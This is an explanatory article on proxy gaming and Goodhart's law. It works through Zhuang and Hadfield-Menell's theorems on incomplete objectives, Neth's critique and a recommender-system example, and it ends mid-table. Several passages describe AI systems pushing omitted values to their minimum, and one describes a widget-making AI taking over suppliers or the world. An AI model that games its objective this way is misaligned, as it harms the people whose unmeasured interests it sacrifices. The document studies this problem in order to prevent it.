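# Managing sensitivity to proxy features to prevent proxy gaming in optimisation

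## What proxies and features are, and when a proxy fails

A proxy is a simplified measure that people optimise in place of the thing they value. For example, a school wants its students to gain knowledge, but knowledge is hard to observe directly, so officials use scores on standardised tests instead. In the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza describes how students or teachers can raise the scores without adding any knowledge, so that the scores stop measuring what their designers intended.

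Proxy gaming is the pursuit of a proxy at the expense of the value it stands for. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled this mathematically, mainly for an AI system given an incomplete goal. They also proposed a remedy in which the optimiser may only trade the aspect of the world that matters least at the margin for the one that matters most, with everything else held fixed, and then repeats the process. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth applies the model to measures of all kinds, but disputes their account of when proxies do harm and doubts that anyone could use the remedy.

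### An old problem with many names

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure, is usually credited to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Also in 1975, Steven Kerr published a classic management paper on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. In a typical case from management research, the manufacturer Lincoln Electric paid its typists by the keystroke, and they apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key.

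John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that such cases are instances of a single phenomenon, proxy failure, which recurs in institutions, brains, evolution and artificial intelligence. In their account, a "regulator" (anything with an apparent goal, from a government to a population of peahens) rewards or selects "agents" according to a proxy. The proxy comes under pressure to diverge from the goal when this feedback has consequences for the agents, which drives the proxy upwards, and the system is complex enough to allow ways of raising the proxy without advancing the goal. This pressure does not always lead to failure. For example, a firm may go bankrupt if its internal targets drift too far from profitability, so its managers have a reason to monitor those targets.

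The opening example is Hanoi in 1902. French colonial officials feared bubonic plague, so they paid a reward for each dead rat. When the corpses became a nuisance, they paid one cent for each tail instead. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Rats without tails began to appear around the city, perhaps because catchers had let them go to breed, and some people farmed rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, people released the now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

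On this account, a proxy can be gamed without any intent to deceive. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, so the slower newborns die. In 1920, an observer saw 18 newborn Virginia opossums reach a pouch and compete for 13 teats. John and colleagues treat speed as the mother's proxy for offspring quality, and the newborns' exceptionally strong forearms as a way of gaming it, because a weak infant that has put its energy into its arms can beat a healthier sibling that grew evenly.

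In a commentary published with the article by John and colleagues, the biologist Peter Nonacs denies that this is a proxy failure. He argues that a newborn female is a future mother, so she gains nothing in evolutionary terms if winning a teat weakens the rest of her body so much that she dies before breeding. Selection should therefore favour the division of effort that gives her the best chance of reaching motherhood, which is also her mother's goal. John and colleagues reply that nobody can diagnose a proxy failure without first saying whose goal counts. They suggest that strong forearms may benefit each individual and still have confined marsupials to a narrow range of ways of life, with no marsupial whales or bats.

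That reply saves the claim but makes the verdict depend on which goal we choose. The same forearms are a failure under one goal and a success under another, and the list of cases is long partly because the goal can be chosen freely. Hanoi is a clearer case because the officials had an explicit goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell avoid the dispute by writing the goal into their model as a function.

### States, features and costs

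The model describes a state of the world as a list of numbers, s = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). Each number is the value of one feature, an aspect of the world that bears on how good things are: one person's well-being, say, or the amount of beauty in a city. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write "attribute".) Some features are easy to measure and some may be impossible to measure, but in the model each has a value all the same. The remaining parts are these:

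- True utility, U(s), is a single number for how good state s is, taking every relevant feature into account. More of any feature, with the others unchanged, raises it.
- Proxy utility, P(s), is the simpler function that the optimiser maximises. In the basic model it depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. A feature that affects true utility but not the proxy is an omitted feature.
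- The cost function, c(s), gives the amount of a limited resource, such as money, time or attention, that a state uses. By convention a state is affordable when c(s) ≤ 0, and a cost of exactly zero leaves nothing to spare. More of any feature costs more.
- The lower bound of a feature, bᵢ, is the smallest value it can take.

A feasible state satisfies both the resource limit, c(s) ≤ 0, and the lower limit on every feature, sᵢ ≥ bᵢ. Cost rises with every feature, so once a state uses the whole resource, one feature can increase only if another decreases.

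Optimisation is a path through the feasible states from some starting state. The main requirement is that proxy utility approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the optimiser as a black box. The path may be indirect, and without a further assumption it may even reduce omitted features for no gain in proxy utility. Their central results therefore hold for any method of optimisation, but they describe where the path leads, not how soon it gets there. Neth points out that this generality limits the results, because they describe only the long run. An organisation that drops a metric after a year may never reach the point where optimising it does harm. Optimisation pressure is how far a process pushes towards the states that the proxy rates highest, and the basic theorems describe what happens when that pressure has no limit.

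The model assumes that true utility exists, and so that there is some correct way to weigh one person's well-being against another's, or happiness against beauty. It doesn't require anyone to be able to write true utility down, and anyone who could both write it down and measure it would have little use for a proxy. Fernández-Dols (2024), in another commentary on the article about proxy failure, rejects a similar assumption. He argues that most abstract goals have several meanings and can't be faithfully translated into a single concrete measure, so it makes no sense to sort proxies into successes and failures.

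This objection has a partial answer. Saying that things have got worse requires only an ordering of states from worse to better, and that ordering stays the same if every utility is doubled or increased by 10. Neth notes that even an incomplete ordering is enough for some of the conditions under which proxies fail. Someone who doubts that justice comes in exact quantities can therefore still use the model, but only if they accept that some states are better than others.

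The basic model also leaves out uncertainty because it gives each change to the world a definite result. Neth sketches an extension in which each number in the list is the expected value of a feature. True utility then depends only on these expected values, so correlations among the features don't affect it.

### Three kinds of proxy

A subset proxy depends on only some of the features that matter. Neth's example is a university department that measures research success by its publication count. Publishing papers is part of success, but so are significance and originality, and the count measures neither. At first the count and the research improve together, but under enough pressure to raise the count, the department floods journals with variations of the same paper.

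A tradeoff proxy rises with every feature that matters but gives them the wrong relative weights. Suppose true utility is 3x + y, and someone who does not know the weights maximises x + y instead. Giving up one unit of x for two units of y raises the proxy by 1 but lowers true utility by 1.

A correlated proxy accompanies what people value under ordinary behaviour but is not part of what they value. Hanoi's rat tails are an example. The officials wanted fewer live rats and had no use for the tails themselves. A delivered tail was decent evidence of a dead rat until the bounty gave people a reason to produce tails by other means.

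Which kind of proxy something is depends on what one lists as a feature. A step count is a subset proxy for health if walking is itself part of being healthy, and a correlated proxy if walking is only a sign of health. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem says that fully optimising a subset proxy drives the omitted features to their lower bounds, and Neth shows that this extends to correlated proxies. A tradeoff proxy omits no features, so the theorem does not apply to it.

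### Failing, and merely falling short

John and colleagues use "proxy failure" for any divergence between a proxy and its goal, even if the proxy still does some good. Neth borrows the term but applies it only when optimising the proxy eventually lowers true utility below its starting level. By this stricter definition, a proxy can fall far short of the best outcome without failing.

Neth gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), where true utility is x + y. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and both features are at least 0. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true utility of about 6.64. If the proxy is x alone because beauty is hard to measure, fully optimising the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true utility of about 4.25.

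Whether that is a failure depends on the starting state. From (3, 3), where true utility is 6, the world loses about 1.75, and the proxy has failed. From (2, 2), where true utility is 4, the same proxy leads to the same end state and the world gains about 0.25. Neth defines a measure for each comparison:

- Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state where the proxy peaks. It is about 2.4 from either start.
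- Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the state where the proxy peaks. It is about 1.75 from (3, 3) and about −0.25 from (2, 2).

Actual loss cannot exceed ideal loss, since no starting state is better than the best one. Ideal loss is the most it would be worth giving up to discover true utility and maximise that instead. If actual loss is positive, the organisation would have done better to leave things alone.

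True utility can end higher than it started even if it fell along the way. From (2, 2), the optimiser might first raise x to 4 while leaving y unchanged, which uses up the resource and raises true utility to 6. It would then trade beauty away until true utility fell to 4.25. Anyone able to observe true utility would have wanted to stop at 6, but the outcome is still better than the starting state, so the proxy has not failed by the stricter definition.

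### A recommender system with four features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system, the software that decides which videos, articles or posts a user sees. Four features matter:

- A, the advertising revenue that the system earns through watch time or clicks
- B, the quality of engagement, meaning how far people have meaningful interactions
- C, the diversity of the content
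- D, the well-being of the community as a whole

True utility is A + B + C + D. The numbers have no units, and a point of revenue counts as much as a point of well-being. The limited resource is users' attention and screen space, and the cost function is A² + B² + C² + D² − 100, so the squares of the four features may sum to at most 100. Because the features are squared, each further point of a feature uses more of the resource than the one before. Raising a feature from 2 to 3 uses 5 units, and raising it from 8 to 9 uses 17.

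Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start the system with a chronological or random ranking, which leaves diversity and community well-being high, but they give no figures for this state. Let the starting state be (2, 4, 4, 8), in the order A, B, C, D, and let no feature fall below 0; both assumptions are additions to their example. The squares, 4, 16, 16 and 64, add up to 100, which uses the resource exactly, and true utility is 18.

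The best feasible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a true utility of 20. For any four numbers, the sum of the squares equals a quarter of the squared total plus the sum of their squared distances from their average. Any unevenness therefore uses resource that could have raised the total. In the starting state, the average is 4.5 and unevenness uses 19 of the 100 units.

Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers optimise the subset proxy A + B instead of the total. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, true utility under this proxy rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. Using any other pair of features as the proxy also ends in a loss.

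The same pattern can occur from (2, 4, 4, 8), where the proxy is 6. Lowering D from 8 to 6 frees 28 units of the resource, enough to raise A from 2 to about 5.66, and true utility rises to about 19.66. The proxy can still rise to its maximum of about 14.14, where A and B are both about 7.07 and C and D are both 0. True utility is then also about 14.14, which is 3.86 below its starting value and 5.86 below its maximum.

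## Why omitted features fall to their minimum, and when that does harm

When the recommender system's proxy reached its maximum, content diversity and community well-being were both at 0, the lowest values the example allowed. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern, in which a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalised this observation as a theorem.

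### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 applies to any subset proxy that is continuous (small changes in the features make only small changes in the proxy) and increases with every feature it depends on. If optimising such a proxy converges to a state s*, every omitted feature is at its lower bound in s*.

To prove it, suppose that some omitted feature k is still above its lower bound in s*.

1. Lower k by a small amount, ε, that keeps it above the bound. Cost rises with every feature, so the new state costs less than s* and leaves some of the resource to spare.
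2. The proxy does not depend on k, so proxy utility stays the same.
3. Raise a feature j that the proxy does depend on by a small amount, δ. The cost function is continuous, so a small enough δ costs no more than the reduction in k freed.
4. The resulting state is feasible and has higher proxy utility than s*. Optimisation still has further to go, which contradicts the assumption that it had come to rest.

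The size of the loss makes no difference to the proxy. Trading a large loss of community well-being for a small gain in advertising revenue still raises the proxy, because it does not include well-being.

The proof does not use true utility, so the result also holds for proxies that are correlated with it. Suppose true utility is x, and someone chooses y as the proxy because it usually rises with x. If x and y draw on the same resource, maximising y still drives x to its lower bound. Neth offers this to explain why correlations tend to disappear under optimisation pressure.

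The proof depends on features competing for a single resource. An omitted feature would not have to fall if maintaining it used none of that resource, or if it helped to raise the proxy. For example, if users left a platform when its community deteriorated, revenue would fall along with well-being, so a system that maximised revenue would have to preserve some well-being. The model excludes such cases by assuming that every feature uses up some of the resource.

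Convergence is a milder assumption. If the resource limit and the lower bounds confine the features to a bounded region, the omitted features approach their lower bounds even if the path keeps moving among states with equally high proxy utility instead of converging.

The essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* disputes Russell's remark, arguing that omitted variables go to extremes only if the optimiser knows its environment perfectly. Neth's extension of the model to expected values partly answers this objection. An optimiser that can't foresee the exact result can still lower the expected value of an omitted feature to raise the expected value of a proxy feature. Its uncertainty protects the omitted feature only if it makes this trade too risky for the proxy feature itself.

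Theorem 1 also assumes that no level of the proxy counts as enough. A proxy with a target falls outside the theorem, but optimising it can still be unsafe. In *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, Stuart Armstrong considers an AI system that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient ones 15, and taking over the world 10⁶⁰. A system that maximises output could benefit from taking over the world, while one with a target of exactly 15 seems to have no reason to. But if random events disrupt production and the system's utility is −(w − 15)², where w is output, its expected utility is minus the variance of w, minus the squared distance of average output from 15. Once the average is right, the system can improve its score only by making the variance unusually small, perhaps by building excess capacity or taking control of its suppliers.

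### The recommender system, step by step

The table shows the proxy A + B along one possible path from the starting state (2, 4, 4, 8), where the numbers are revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being. Every state in the table uses the whole resource of 100.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 4, 8) | 6 | 18 |
| (5, 5, 4, 5.83) | 10 | 19.83 |
| (5.29, 5.29, 4, 5.29) | 10.58 | 19.87 |
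| (6, 6, 4, 3.46) | 12 | 19.46 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises at every step, but true utility peaks at 19.87, the highest value possible while diversity stays at 4, and then declines. When the proxy reaches 12, it has made nearly three quarters of its total gain, and true utility is still above its starting value.

Most of the damage comes late. Between (7, 7, 1, 1) and the end, the proxy gains about 0.14 and true utility loses about 1.86, a loss of 13 points for each point gained. Each feature uses up resources equal to the square of its value, so cutting diversity and well-being from 1 to 0 frees only 2 of the 100 units, which adds very little revenue or engagement.

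Another optimiser would finish at the same point but could do harm from the first step. If it began by trading diversity for engagement quality, with revenue and well-being fixed, it would move from (2, 4, 4, 8) to about (2, 5.66, 0, 8), and true utility would fall from 18 to 15.66.

### Why a minimum need not be bad

Neth builds an argument against proxies on Theorem 1:

1. Maximising the proxy brings every omitted feature to its minimum.
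2. It is bad for every omitted feature to be at its minimum.
3. Therefore, maximising the proxy is bad.

The theorem establishes where the features end up but doesn't show that this is bad, and sometimes it isn't. In one of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y alone. With lower bounds of 0, maximising y leads to x = 0 and y = 5. True utility is then 10, the highest feasible value, because each unit of resource adds twice as much true utility when allocated to y as to x.

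A proxy can differ from the goal without causing harm when maximised. In *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth considers a proxy that equals the true goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size. Maximising this proxy is still the best choice under a wide range of assumptions, because the states with the highest proxy scores tend to be good states whose scores were also raised by noise.

Armstrong makes a similar point in *All I know is Goodhart*. If an agent knows only its proxy, and considers any deviation of the true goal from that proxy exactly as likely as the opposite deviation, the deviations cancel out and the agent does best by maximising the proxy. Suppose a factory's proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal it makes. Maximising that number to an extreme is disastrous if the true goal is usable nails, but would do very well under the opposite deviation, where the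 true goal is twice the pieces of metal minus the nails. Nobody has that second goal, but the agent needs some knowledge of what people want to rule it out.

A commenter on Armstrong's essay gives an example where optimising the proxy does cause harm. True utility is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and a shared resource limits x + y to 20. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, true utility rises from 22 to 30 as x grows to 10. The resource is then used up, so any further increase in x reduces y, and true utility falls to 20 at x = 20. The commenter adds that if y were worth less than x, or if the resource were unlimited, there would never be a reason to stop increasing x.

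### Compactness and Theorem 2

To say when optimisation does harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition on true utility and cost together. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states (those with c(s) ≤ 0) whose true utility is at least u must be compact. Compact here means closed (the set includes its own boundary) and bounded (no feature can grow or shrink without limit within it). Since true utility and cost are continuous, the set is always closed, so the condition only requires it to be bounded. This means that moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are infeasible or have true utility below u.

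The condition ignores the features' lower bounds. It fails in Neth's example, where true utility is x + 2y and the limit is x + y ≤ 5. The states (−6, 5) and (−96, 50) both satisfy the limit and have a true utility of 4, and x can keep falling in this way indefinitely as y rises. The condition holds in the example of happiness and beauty, where true utility is x + y and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Neither feature can exceed about 4.32, so if either falls far enough, true utility drops below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that compactness follows if, among other conditions, each feature's worth relative to how much of the limit it uses up approaches zero as the feature grows.

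Optimisation is u-costly if true utility ends at or below u on every path along which proxy utility approaches its maximum. By Theorem 2, compactness holds if and only if, for every level u, every subset proxy covered by Theorem 1 and every omitted feature k, there is some number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever the lower bound of k is below B. Neth restates the theorem with "some" omitted feature, but in the original a low enough lower bound on any one omitted feature is sufficient.

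The proof that compactness leads to harm reuses the exchange from Theorem 1. For a given level u, let S be the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint, have true utility of at least u, and respect the lower bound of every feature other than k. (If S is empty, every feasible state already has true utility below u.) S is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy utility. Lowering k slightly from that state frees resources that can be used to raise a proxy feature. If the lower bound of k is low enough to permit this change, the new state is feasible and has higher proxy utility than any state in S. Once optimisation pushes proxy utility above the maximum in S, true utility must therefore be below u.

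For the other direction, suppose that compactness fails. Then for some level u there is an infinite sequence of feasible states, all with true utility of at least u, along which some feature grows or shrinks without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this sequence to construct a proxy, and a path that pushes the proxy as high as it can go while true utility keeps returning to u or above, so optimising that proxy is not guaranteed to cause lasting harm.

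In the happiness and beauty example, the proxy is happiness, x, and true utility after full optimisation depends on the lower bound on beauty. It is about 4.25 with a bound of 0, about 3.29 with −1, and about −5.68 with −10. Lowering the bound far enough takes true utility below any given level, but the loss is limited for any fixed bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's phrase "arbitrarily costly" therefore describes a family of problems with ever lower bounds.

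The paper's recommender system is a poor illustration of Theorem 2, although the paper presents it as one. Its cost function adds up the squares of the features, so a diversity of −3 would use as much attention as a diversity of 3. The model requires cost to rise with every feature, but here it does so only for values of 0 and above. Moving the lower bounds below 0 would therefore leave the proxy's peak at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), with a true utility of 14.14.

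### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth objects that Theorem 2 shows only that optimising a proxy would make things worse if an omitted feature's lower bound were low enough, not that it does so in any actual case. Maximising happiness from (2, 2) does no lasting harm, because beauty cannot go below 0. If beauty's minimum were below about −0.26, the same optimisation would end below the starting value of 4 and the proxy would fail. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the proxy fails.

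*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as finding conditions under which every proxy that leaves out one feature is catastrophic. That is accurate only if the conditions include low enough bounds as well as compactness.

Neth's other objection is that compactness rules out reasonable utility functions. If true utility never drops below some floor, and u is set to that floor, then every state within the resource limit has true utility of at least u. These states are unbounded, because any feature can shrink forever without breaking the resource limit, so compactness fails for every utility function with a floor. Yet proxies can surely do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get, and some philosophers reject unbounded utility functions anyway because they cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

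To show that the harm remains, Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The ranking of states is the same as before, so the best state and the state where the proxy peaks don't change. Utility drops from about 0.998 at (3, 3) to 0.986.

This objection defeats the theorem as stated, but much of the proof still holds. The step from compactness to harm considers one utility level u at a time, so it needs a compact set only at that level. With the S-shaped utility, the feasible states worth at least 0.5 are those with x + y ≥ 0, which form a compact set, and the same is true of every level between 0 and 1. A low enough bound on beauty therefore still drives utility arbitrarily close to its lower limit of 0. With a bound of −10, for example, utility ends at about 0.003. The dependence on low bounds is the more serious problem, because no change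 to the utility scale removes it.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state that maximises true utility has at least one omitted feature above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, any state that maximises the proxy has all the omitted features at their lower bounds, so it cannot maximise true utility. The recommender system satisfies this condition because its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), and a proxy that uses any two features omits two that should be at 5.

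But optimising a proxy can miss the best state and still improve on the starting state, so Actual Balance uses the starting state as its baseline. It holds if some omitted feature k starts above its lower bound, and every feasible state with k at its lower bound has lower true utility than the starting state. Theorem 1 then implies proxy failure in the strict sense, because optimisation must end in one of those worse states.

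In the recommender example, true utility with well-being at 0 is at most 17.32, reached when the other three features are about 5.77 each. The starting state (2, 4, 4, 8) has a true utility of 18, so Actual Balance holds. In the happiness and beauty example, it holds at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but fails at (2, 2), where true utility is 4, because a state with no beauty can reach 4.25.

Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance. The best feasible state is at least as good as the start, and every state with k at its minimum is worse than the start, so k cannot be at its minimum in the best feasible state.

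Proxies can also fail where Actual Balance does not hold. If the recommender system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), its true utility is 16. A state with no well-being can still reach 17.32, and by symmetry so can a state with no diversity, so the condition fails for both omitted features. Maximising A + B nevertheless ends at 14.14, a loss of 1.86. Actual Balance requires that losing any one omitted feature be worse than the start, however high the other features are, but maximising the proxy eliminates all the omitted features together. To guarantee a loss, it would be enough that every feasible state with all the omitted features at their minimum is worse than the start.

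The conditions also differ in how much they require of a utility scale:

| Condition | What follows for a fully optimised subset proxy | Rescalings that Neth shows to preserve the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | True utility ends at or below any chosen level, if an omitted feature's lower bound is low enough | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant |
| Minimal Balance | The proxy misses the best feasible state | Any that keeps the same states at the top |
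| Actual Balance | The world ends up worse than it started | Any that keeps the order of states |

Neth counts this in favour of the balance conditions, because Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance only that states have an order. Compactness differs less from these conditions than it seems to, because it also survives some rescalings that do more than multiply and add, such as cubing every utility. The only continuous, order-preserving rescalings that destroy compactness are those that give utility a lower bound, as the S-shaped function does.

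The balance conditions determine whether a loss occurs, but not its size. Minimal Balance guarantees a positive ideal proxy loss (the shortfall from the best feasible state), and Actual Balance guarantees a positive actual proxy loss (the fall from the starting state). Maximising happiness from (3, 3) loses about 1.75 on the original scale and about 0.012 on the S-shaped scale. Weighing the ideal loss against the resources needed for better measurement therefore requires more than an ordering of states. If several states tie for the highest proxy utility, the loss also depends on which of them the optimiser reaches. Neth suggests using the worst of the tied states, or assigning probabilities to the different paths.

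### How balanced is the world to begin with?

Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the features to parties bargaining over a fixed budget. The best state corresponds to the ideal settlement, and the proxy represents only some of the parties. Minimal Balance holds unless the ideal settlement gives every unrepresented party nothing, which would be an odd result for a fair bargain.

Unlike parties to a bargain, features have no claims of their own and matter only as much as they contribute to true utility. Neth gives an example in a footnote where a feature should be at its minimum. True utility is x + 2y, the limit is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and both features are at least 0. Because x uses up much of the limit and adds little utility, the best state has x = 0 and y ≈ 3.58. Optimising a proxy that omits x reaches this state, even though compactness holds.

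The argument for Actual Balance is that the present state of the world is at least somewhat well-rounded. Things are usually the way they are for some reason, so people who can't measure everything that matters should hesitate to change them radically. Neth returns to the example of the department that counts publications. Its papers now have some significance. The department might gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but if significance fell to the minimum, no number of papers would make up for the loss.

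Wentworth gives a reason to expect such starting points. In *Constructing Goodhart*, a Soviet nail factory has to meet a target for the number of nails, while the nails' economic value depends on number, size and strength. In a factory set up at random, the moulds would be as likely to be too big as too small, and shrinking one that made nails too big to use would improve both number and size. But real factories don't start at random. Everybody agrees to a change that improves one indicator and harms none, so it happens quickly. The remaining changes improve one indicator at the expense of another, so the sales and quality departments disagree about them.

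A factory that has used up the easy improvements is on the Pareto frontier, which Cross and colleagues define as the set of feasible states from which nobody can raise one feature without lowering another. At that point, any increase in the proxy lowers some other feature.

In the discussion below the essay, a reader gives an example in which the goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and x² + y² must equal 2. Maximising x moves the solution from the best point, (1, 1), to (√2, 0), and the goal falls from 2 to about 1.41. The reply is that the constraint should be an upper limit, x² + y² ≤ 2. Inside the circle, raising x with y fixed always helps, which explains why someone would adopt x as a proxy. The harm begins at the edge, where x can rise further only if y falls.

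Some loss is unavoidable, but it doesn't always outweigh the gain. A subset proxy that could ruin a well-run hospital may improve a badly run one. Wentworth notes that pushing for more nails may help for a while if the factory suffers from needless perfectionism. In the recommender model, the state (0, 0, 0, 10), which devotes all attention to community well-being, is on the Pareto frontier, yet maximising A + B from there raises true utility from 10 to 14.14. Being on the frontier is therefore not enough to establish Actual Balance. The starting state must also be good enough that losing an omitted feature would leave the world worse off, which people can judge only case by case.

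Growth in resources can also change whether optimising the proxy leaves the world worse off than it started. The model holds the resource limit fixed at 100. If the limit rose to R, maximising A + B would end at a true utility of √(2R), which equals the starting value of 18 when R is 162. If R were any higher, fully optimising the proxy would leave the world better off than it started, even with diversity and well-being at 0. Yet the ideal loss would have grown from 5.86 at R = 100 to 7.46 at R = 162. A comparison with the past can therefore make a bad proxy look harmless during rapid growth.

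### Before the limit

These results concern only the long run, so nobody can use them to decide when to stop optimising. In the recommender table, stopping when the proxy reached 12 would have gained 1.46 points of true utility and stopping at 14 would have lost 2, yet Theorem 1 holds in both cases.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI agent that receives only a limited amount of information about the true reward. Unless that amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe, and would do better to ignore the proxy. But for any amount of information, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The same proxy problem can therefore be harmless or disastrous depending on how capable the optimiser is, which a result about the limit alone would not show.

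Neth accepts that short-run results would be desirable but notes that they would require assumptions about how the optimiser moves. Events outside the optimiser's control may also keep the omitted features away from their minimum. Neth thinks it unwise to count on this, because such events could just as well push the world into states where the proxy no longer works.

### Broad and narrow utility functions

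Neth argues that these results pose a dilemma for decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, which recommends maximising a utility function. A broad utility function is sensitive to many features of the world, so it is a credible measure of value, but nobody can write it down and calculate with it. People can calculate with a narrow utility function, which is sensitive to only a few features, such as money, but maximising it leads to proxy failure.

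Neth applies this to cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism (the movement that tries to do the most good with given resources). Both rely on metrics that are narrow in this sense. If they maximised those metrics, they would often defeat their own purpose in the long run.

Neth argues that designers cannot avoid the problem by declining to write down a utility function. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising some utility function. One axiom is that a person who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Designers could require an AI system only to obey these axioms, but that would guarantee only that its preferences are coherent. The system could satisfy every axiom and still kill everyone. Requiring it to learn human preferences as well brings the original difficulty back, because learning someone's preferences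 is, under suitable assumptions, equivalent to learning their utility function.

The dilemma is only as strong as the case for harm from narrow functions, which assumes Actual Balance and optimisation that runs to completion. Much practical use of decision theory meets neither assumption. A council that uses cost-benefit analysis to compare three bridge designs is choosing among only three states, and possibly none of them has an omitted feature at its minimum. The argument is stronger for a council that ties every budget to the same measure year after year and rewards its staff for finding new ways to raise that measure.

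## Sensitivity, or what a feature is worth relative to its cost

Repeatedly pushing up one measure starts to do harm when the resources it uses would do more good elsewhere. To compare the uses of a resource, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature, which later decides which features their exchange rule pairs:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂c/∂sᵢ)

Here the partial derivative ∂U/∂sᵢ is the rate at which true utility U rises as feature i rises and every other feature stays the same. Economists call it marginal utility. The corresponding rate for cost, ∂c/∂sᵢ, is the marginal cost. Dividing marginal utility by marginal cost gives the true utility gained per unit of resource spent on a small increase in the feature.

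In the recommender system, true utility is A + B + C + D, so every feature has a marginal utility of 1. Cost is the sum of the squared features, so a feature with value v has a marginal cost of 2v and a sensitivity of 1/(2v). In the starting state (2, 4, 4, 8), sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue, 0.125 for both engagement quality and diversity, and 0.0625 for community well-being.

The difference between two features' sensitivities approximates the value of a small trade between them. Moving one unit of resource from well-being to revenue should gain about 0.25 − 0.0625, or 0.19. Revenue now uses 5 units instead of 4, so A rises from 2 to √5, about 2.236. Well-being uses 63 units instead of 64, so D falls from 8 to about 7.937. True utility therefore rises by about 0.17. The estimate is slightly too high because revenue's sensitivity falls as revenue grows, while well-being's sensitivity rises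 as well-being shrinks. The error is larger for larger trades. The same method estimates a gain of 1.875 from moving ten units, but the actual gain is 1.09.

Household budgets work the same way. In Macmillan's *Optimal Consumption*, a consumer named Sammy would gain about 3 units of utility by spending another dollar on clams and lose about 1 by spending a dollar less on potatoes. Moving the dollar from potatoes to clams therefore gains about 2 units.

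### Why the definition includes cost

Without the cost term, the recommender system's four features would look interchangeable, because a point of any of them adds 1 to true utility. Marginal utility alone can also rank features in the wrong order. Suppose true utility is 3x + y and the cost is 6x + y. A point of x is worth three times as much as a point of y but uses six times as much of the resource. The sensitivities are therefore 0.5 for x and 1 for y, and trading one point of x for six points of y raises true utility by 3.

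Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest thinking of sensitivity as how much people care about a feature in the current state, but that description fits marginal utility better. In the starting state, a point of revenue and a point of well-being matter equally, but revenue is four times as sensitive because increasing it from a low level takes few resources. A feature can matter a great deal and still have low sensitivity if increasing it takes many resources.

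Dividing by cost also makes a feature's units irrelevant. If the designers measured revenue in cents instead of dollars, its marginal utility and marginal cost would both fall by a factor of 100, and its sensitivity would not change. Rescaling true utility does change sensitivities, but a smooth rescaling with a positive slope everywhere multiplies all of them in a given state by the same factor, so the features keep their order. The S-shaped utility function that Neth uses against compactness therefore has the same most sensitive feature in each state as the original function. The gap between two sensitivities, however, depends on the utility scale.

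Sensitivity always concerns true utility. How much a score or reward changes with a feature is a separate quantity, the score response.

### How sensitivity changes from state to state

The table shows the sensitivities along the path that raised the proxy A + B from 6 to its maximum.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
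| (2, 4, 4, 8) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 18 |
| (5, 5, 4, 5.83) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.086 | 19.83 |
| (5.29, 5.29, 4, 5.29) | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 19.87 |
| (6, 6, 4, 3.46) | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.144 | 19.46 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 |

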